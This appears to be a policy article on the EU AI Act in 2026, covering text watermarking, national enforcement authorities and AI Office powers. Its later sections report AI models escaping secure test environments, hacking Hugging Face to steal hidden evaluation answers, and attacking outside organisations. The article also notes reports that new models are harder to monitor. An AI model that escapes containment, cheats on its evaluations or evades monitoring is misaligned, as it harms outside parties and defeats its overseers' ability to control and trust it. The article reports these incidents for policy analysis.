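The grace period covered only this duty. An advertising agency that used the older generator in October to make a realistic fake photograph of a politician still had to label it. If the agency didn't, the photograph would have neither a label nor a mark that software could detect.

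### How a text watermark works

Text is harder to mark than an image because a paragraph has only its words in which to hide a pattern, while an image has millions of pixels. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), a study for the European Commission, divides the available techniques into five groups, one of which is watermarking.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. After "The weather today was cold and", it might choose "overcast" or "grey", and either would be fine. The watermark changes the source of the randomness. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a secret key and the few preceding words now determine the choice. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text,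 a method Google DeepMind published in 2024.

A simplified version of that method runs like this:

1. The model draws two candidates for the next token, using its normal probabilities.
2. The key and the preceding words assign each candidate a 0 or a 1, as unpredictably as a coin toss.
3. The candidate with a 1 beats the one with a 0. If they tie, chance decides.
4. To check a text later, someone with the key works out the number for every token and counts the 1s.

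In ordinary text, about half the tokens get a 1. In marked text, whenever the two candidates differ, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, because it gets a 0 only if both candidates did. If the candidates differ at half of the positions, a marked text of 200 tokens will have about 125 ones, while an unmarked text will have about 100, give or take 7. Fewer than one unmarked text in 3,000 would reach 125 by chance. With 20 tokens, the expected counts are 12.5 and 10, and about one unmarked text in eight would have 13 or more ones. The real method repeats the contest many times for each token, which strengthens the signal, but short texts are still hard to classify.

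The watermark also depends on there being more than one suitable next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only suitable word is "Mathematica", so both candidates will be the same and the key makes no difference. Computer code and factual passages therefore carry a weaker mark than an essay does.

### The dispute over Claude's watermark

Anthropic's plan to watermark text from its Claude models drew criticism in August. Some reports gave 2 August as the start date, but Anthropic's explanation of 14 August referred to "future Claude models". Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to Europe.

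*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a Euractiv report in which critics said that the watermark must by definition harm the text because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at Sheffield who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with the major providers, the threshold was 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at Pisa and another co-chair, agreed with her.

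The critics' claim isn't true "by definition". In the example above, the key is as likely to favour "grey" as "overcast", so over many sentences each word turns up as often as before. Google also tested watermarked answers on some Gemini users and found no significant difference in their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The test covered almost 20 million responses, according to CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp*. These ratings are crude and might miss a small loss of quality, for example in a poem, and Google had an interest in the result. But the critics have offered no comparable evidence.

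In #109, Uuk set unnamed critics against two people who had led the drafting of the code. The drafters know the subject well, but they were defending their own work. Uuk also left out a better objection, about what readers will take the mark to mean.

The watermark can't distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could mark them as AI-generated. Anthropic has a good answer on proofreading, because if Claude corrects only a few commas, nearly all the words are still the author's and there may be too little of the mark to detect. It has no good answer on translation, since Claude chooses every word and the text carries the full mark.

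This is hardest on people who work in a second language, as CEPA points out. A researcher who writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it will submit a marked text, though every idea in it is the researcher's own. The Scholarly Kitchen's *We Can Now Track AI Generated Content* (2026) predicts that readers will make uninformed snap judgments about such cases.

Anthropic may be marking more than the law requires. Article 50 exempts systems to the extent that they assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning, and a faithful translation arguably preserves the meaning. But a watermark built into the model is hard to apply to some tasks and not others. Legal scholars at CREATe, a research centre, think that at this scale it is reasonable to treat fully generated text the same as text written with some help from Claude.

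Defenders can fairly reply that a watermark is not an accusation. Anthropic states that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" and that a missing one doesn't prove human authorship. The mark also doesn't identify the user. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* welcomes the marking as a step towards transparency but argues that people need a shared understanding of how to read it.

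In early December that was still hard to develop, because few people could check a text for a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3, but the text detector is in private preview for regulators, the media, researchers, educational organisations and a few other groups. Students cannot test their own essays for the mark before handing them in, though their university can apply to do so.

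## Enforcement before and after 2 August 2026

The AI Office in Brussels has sole charge of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, and, since the omnibus, of some AI systems. National authorities police most of the rest. An advertising agency that publishes an unlabelled deepfake, for example, answers to the market surveillance authority in its own country.

The national authorities have strong formal powers. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can inspect a provider's documents, datasets and source code, monitor systems remotely, request corrections and impose penalties. They must also accept complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach. Each member state also needs a notifying authority, which approves the outside assessors that check some high-risk systems before sale.

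In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) reports researchers' concern that the Act's reliance on national authorities could lead to uneven enforcement. EU data protection law also relies on national authorities, but it requires them to handle cross-border cases through a "one-stop shop", which the AI Act lacks.

### The national authorities

Member states had to name both authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026 the Commission's public list had contact points for eight of the 27 countries, as Marcelin reported. In April it still had eight, and three of those appointments (in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) awaited final adoption. According to the Future of Life Institute's own overview, as of 17 June nine states had named both authorities, twelve had partly done so, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia,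 Estonia and Greece) had named neither.

The Commission's list probably understated member states' progress. It omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which FLI counts as complete, and marked Slovenia as pending although its law had been in force since November 2025. FLI's count seems more careful. But FLI's twelve partial cases include Germany and France, whose bills had not yet passed, so most people in the EU still lived in a country without a full set of authorities.

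Even FLI's count may be too high. It treats Denmark as complete because of a law that took effect in August 2025, but on 6 August 2026 B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor and that Danes had no way to complain. Both could be right if the 2025 law covers only the parts of the Act that applied at the time.

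Poland plans to create a new body, the Commission for the Development and Security of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI). In #103, the Future of Life Institute summarised a report on the commission by Eric Kliszcz of the broadcaster TVP World. KRiBSI would inspect companies, impose penalties, order systems off the market and run regulatory sandboxes. Parliament would appoint the chair with the Senate's consent, and representatives of several existing regulators would support the chair and two deputies. The lower house passed the bill on 11 June, and six days later it was still waiting for the Senate.

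According to the summary, KRiBSI would issue permits for high-risk systems in education, employment, critical infrastructure and migration. This is surprising because the AI Act doesn't require such permits, and the firm that sells the CV program can assess its own product. Either Poland planned to go further than the Act, or "permit" is a loose word for something else in the bill.

Ireland assigned enforcement of the AI Act to existing bodies. A 2025 regulation made fifteen of them market surveillance authorities and named four notifying authorities, with the enterprise minister as the single point of contact. A new National AI Office was to take over the minister's role and coordinate the other authorities by 2 August 2026, though it is unclear whether it opened on time. Under the Irish model, people who already know medical devices oversee medical software. But a company selling to hospitals,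 banks and employers could face several authorities that interpret the same rule differently, so the model depends heavily on the coordinating office.

The omnibus made the late start less harmful, because national authorities won't have to enforce the high-risk rules until December 2027. From then, some deployers must also send them assessments of how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights. The Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. But authorities need to enforce the bans and the Article 50 duties now. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reminded governments that enforcement depends on authorities with enough resources. The Commission can open infringement procedures against countries that haven't named any authorities.

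### The Advisory Forum

The Commission was late with its own appointments too. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum of companies, academics and civil society groups to advise the Commission and the member states. Applications closed in September 2025. Seven months later the Forum still didn't exist, and 35 organisations and researchers asked the AI Office for a timetable, as the Future of Life Institute reported in #101.

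The signatories called the Forum the only formal channel for civil society in the Act's implementation. They also said its absence was a missed opportunity to test the omnibus, which the Commission had discussed in "Reality Checks" with a small group mostly from industry. The Forum did come too late to have a say in the omnibus, the biggest change to the Act so far. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members on 1 June, more than three weeks after negotiators had settled the omnibus.

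The Forum elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese company Starkdata represents commercial ones. Members also adopted rules of procedure. Fourteen months after applications closed, they were still deciding what to advise on, and they discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects.

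The Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts on the same day as the Forum. The panel has a more direct role in enforcement than the Forum because it can formally alert the AI Office to a risk from a particular GPAI model.

### What the AI Office can do to a model provider

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained four main powers over GPAI providers, which the AI Office exercises:

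1. **Documents (Article 91).** The Office can demand technical documentation and other information from the provider.
2. **Evaluations (Article 92).** It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give them access.
3. **Corrective measures (Article 93).** It can require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.
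4. **Fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes.

The ceiling is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the ceiling is €15 million, or 15% of turnover, because the fixed amount is higher than 3% of turnover for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

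The newsletter explained these powers twice before they took effect. In #99, Uuk summarised an overview by Eliška Andrš, whom he identified as a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). She pointed out that national authorities can set the process in motion by asking the Commission to act, and companies that build on a GPAI model can do so by complaining about its provider. Issue #103 summarised a Lawfare article by Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School and included a guide to Article 50, which it labelled as FLI's.

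The Lawfare summary describes the fines too narrowly. It gives only the 3% figure and mentions fines only for failing to comply with information or evaluation requests. Article 101 also covers breaches of the GPAI duties themselves and failure to comply with an order under Article 93, so a provider that answers every request can still be fined for breaching its copyright duties.

The Act leaves much of the procedure to the Commission, including how it selects outside experts for an evaluation and what safeguards a company has before a fine. In December 2025 the Commission was drafting a single implementing act (a set of detailed, binding rules) to cover all this, according to MLex's *Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission*. The Act itself requires the Commission to show a company the preliminary findings and let it respond before fining it.

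In an FAQ that Uuk covered in #103, the Office called technical compliance dialogues its primary tool and expected them to intensify, if anything, after August, with formal powers used where dialogue proved insufficient. This is sensible for a small office, since a meeting between engineers can often settle an issue that lawyers would dispute for months. However, outsiders can't tell whether a confidential dialogue is making progress, and a company that doesn't want to change its practices has an incentive to prolong it. Christoph expected the Office's early choices about sequence, and its treatment of companies that had signed the GPAI code, to shape how seriously providers took it.

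Reported staff figures for the AI Office differ. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from a Czech website, puts the enforcement team at 36. Eight think tanks wanted 160 by 2030. The website describes the 36 as responsible for all of Europe, which ignores the national authorities, but it plausibly predicts that enforcement will be selective and driven by complaints.

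The AI Office has made it easier to complain by opening an online tool for the public, another for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a separate channel for firms that build on someone else's model.

### Mythos, before the powers began

In the spring, the newsletter covered a case that showed how little the Office could demand before August. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it. Uuk mentioned Europe's access to frontier AI in the subtitle of #100 on 20 April, included three items on Mythos in #101, and named the model in the title of issue #102 of The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026).

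The Commission's information came voluntarily from Anthropic, which briefed officials on Mythos's cyber capabilities and on Project Glasswing, a coalition of firms it had assembled to patch vulnerabilities. Anthropic also offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic's head of public policy, Virkkunen and the head of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, to a hearing. Anthropic had signed the GPAI code, under which it was expected to deal with cyber risks, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce the duties behind the code.

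Britain responded faster than the EU, although it had no comparable law. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain noted, in an article that the Future of Life Institute summarised in #101, that the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of Mythos's cyber capabilities within six days. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. Farrell wanted the EU to combine this kind of expertise with its legal powers, because the British approach relies on companies' goodwill.

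He also argued that the Act gave the Office a basis for some oversight of Mythos, because it covers systemic risks throughout a model's life, even before training is complete. But he said this held only if Anthropic planned to deploy the model in the EU. The Office's position is much weaker if a company keeps a dangerous model to itself.

### The escaped agents

A more serious case of the same problem followed in July. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in third-party software and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web, the models were trying to cheat on their evaluation by stealing the hidden answers. Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

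Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported his call for the AI Office to be more active. Providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Office. If Benifei is right, OpenAI was either slow to report or thought the duty didn't apply to a test.

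The Office first used its new powers within weeks of getting them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reported that the Office had sent requests for information about security by 9 September, but did not name the recipients. On 9 October Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape, and about external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The panel met that day to discuss loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

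Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies under scrutiny. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient and made formal requests, following the order its FAQ had described. It isn't clear whether these requests were part of the September round or came later.

By then the Commission faced criticism for its pace. Uuk reported in #112 that Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, had called enforcement "not on the level" he would like. A New York Times item in the same issue blamed limited staff and budgets. Voss's criticism is a little harsh on the Office, which sent its first requests about five weeks after gaining the power to do so. It is fairer as a criticism of the Commission as a whole, which had known since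 2024 when the powers would start and still had only about 40 people in the safety unit.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to a report by Maximilian Henning that Uuk summarised in #115, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

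The same issue carried an open letter in which three organisations, including Farrell's Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The letter's best point is that the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results, since providers largely declare for themselves that they meet the most demanding duties. More letters from Brussels won't achieve that unless the Office can also run its own tests.

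On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

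The companies' best defence is probably the research exemption. Under Article 2(8), the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development of AI systems and models before they go on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers argue that they fall outside the Act, whatever damage they caused. Other laws, such as those against hacking, would still apply.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg took the opposing view that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 of the Act offers some support for this. It requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would have little effect if everything a company did before release were exempt.

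Much therefore depends on whether the models were already on the EU market when they escaped. The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models, Sol, as the company's flagship. If customers in Europe could already use it, OpenAI will find it hard to call the test pre-market research. If a model was still unreleased, the companies have the stronger argument, and the Office would have to show that the failure also affected the risks of a model on the market.

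The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception seems unlikely to apply here. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The models attacked real servers at Hugging Face, but nobody at OpenAI intended them to attack another company.

Research deserves protection because a university lab shouldn't have to meet a commercial provider's duties before it can run an experiment. It is less clear why the exemption should also protect a large company whose test harms outsiders. A broad reading would also make the Office wait for a model's release before acting, when some of the riskiest work would already be under way.

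OpenAI could also point to the dates, because its models broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could impose fines. The underlying duties already applied, so the Commission can still investigate the break-in, but OpenAI would probably challenge a fine for it. The Commission would have a stronger case if it fined either company for giving a misleading answer to the questions it sent in the autumn.
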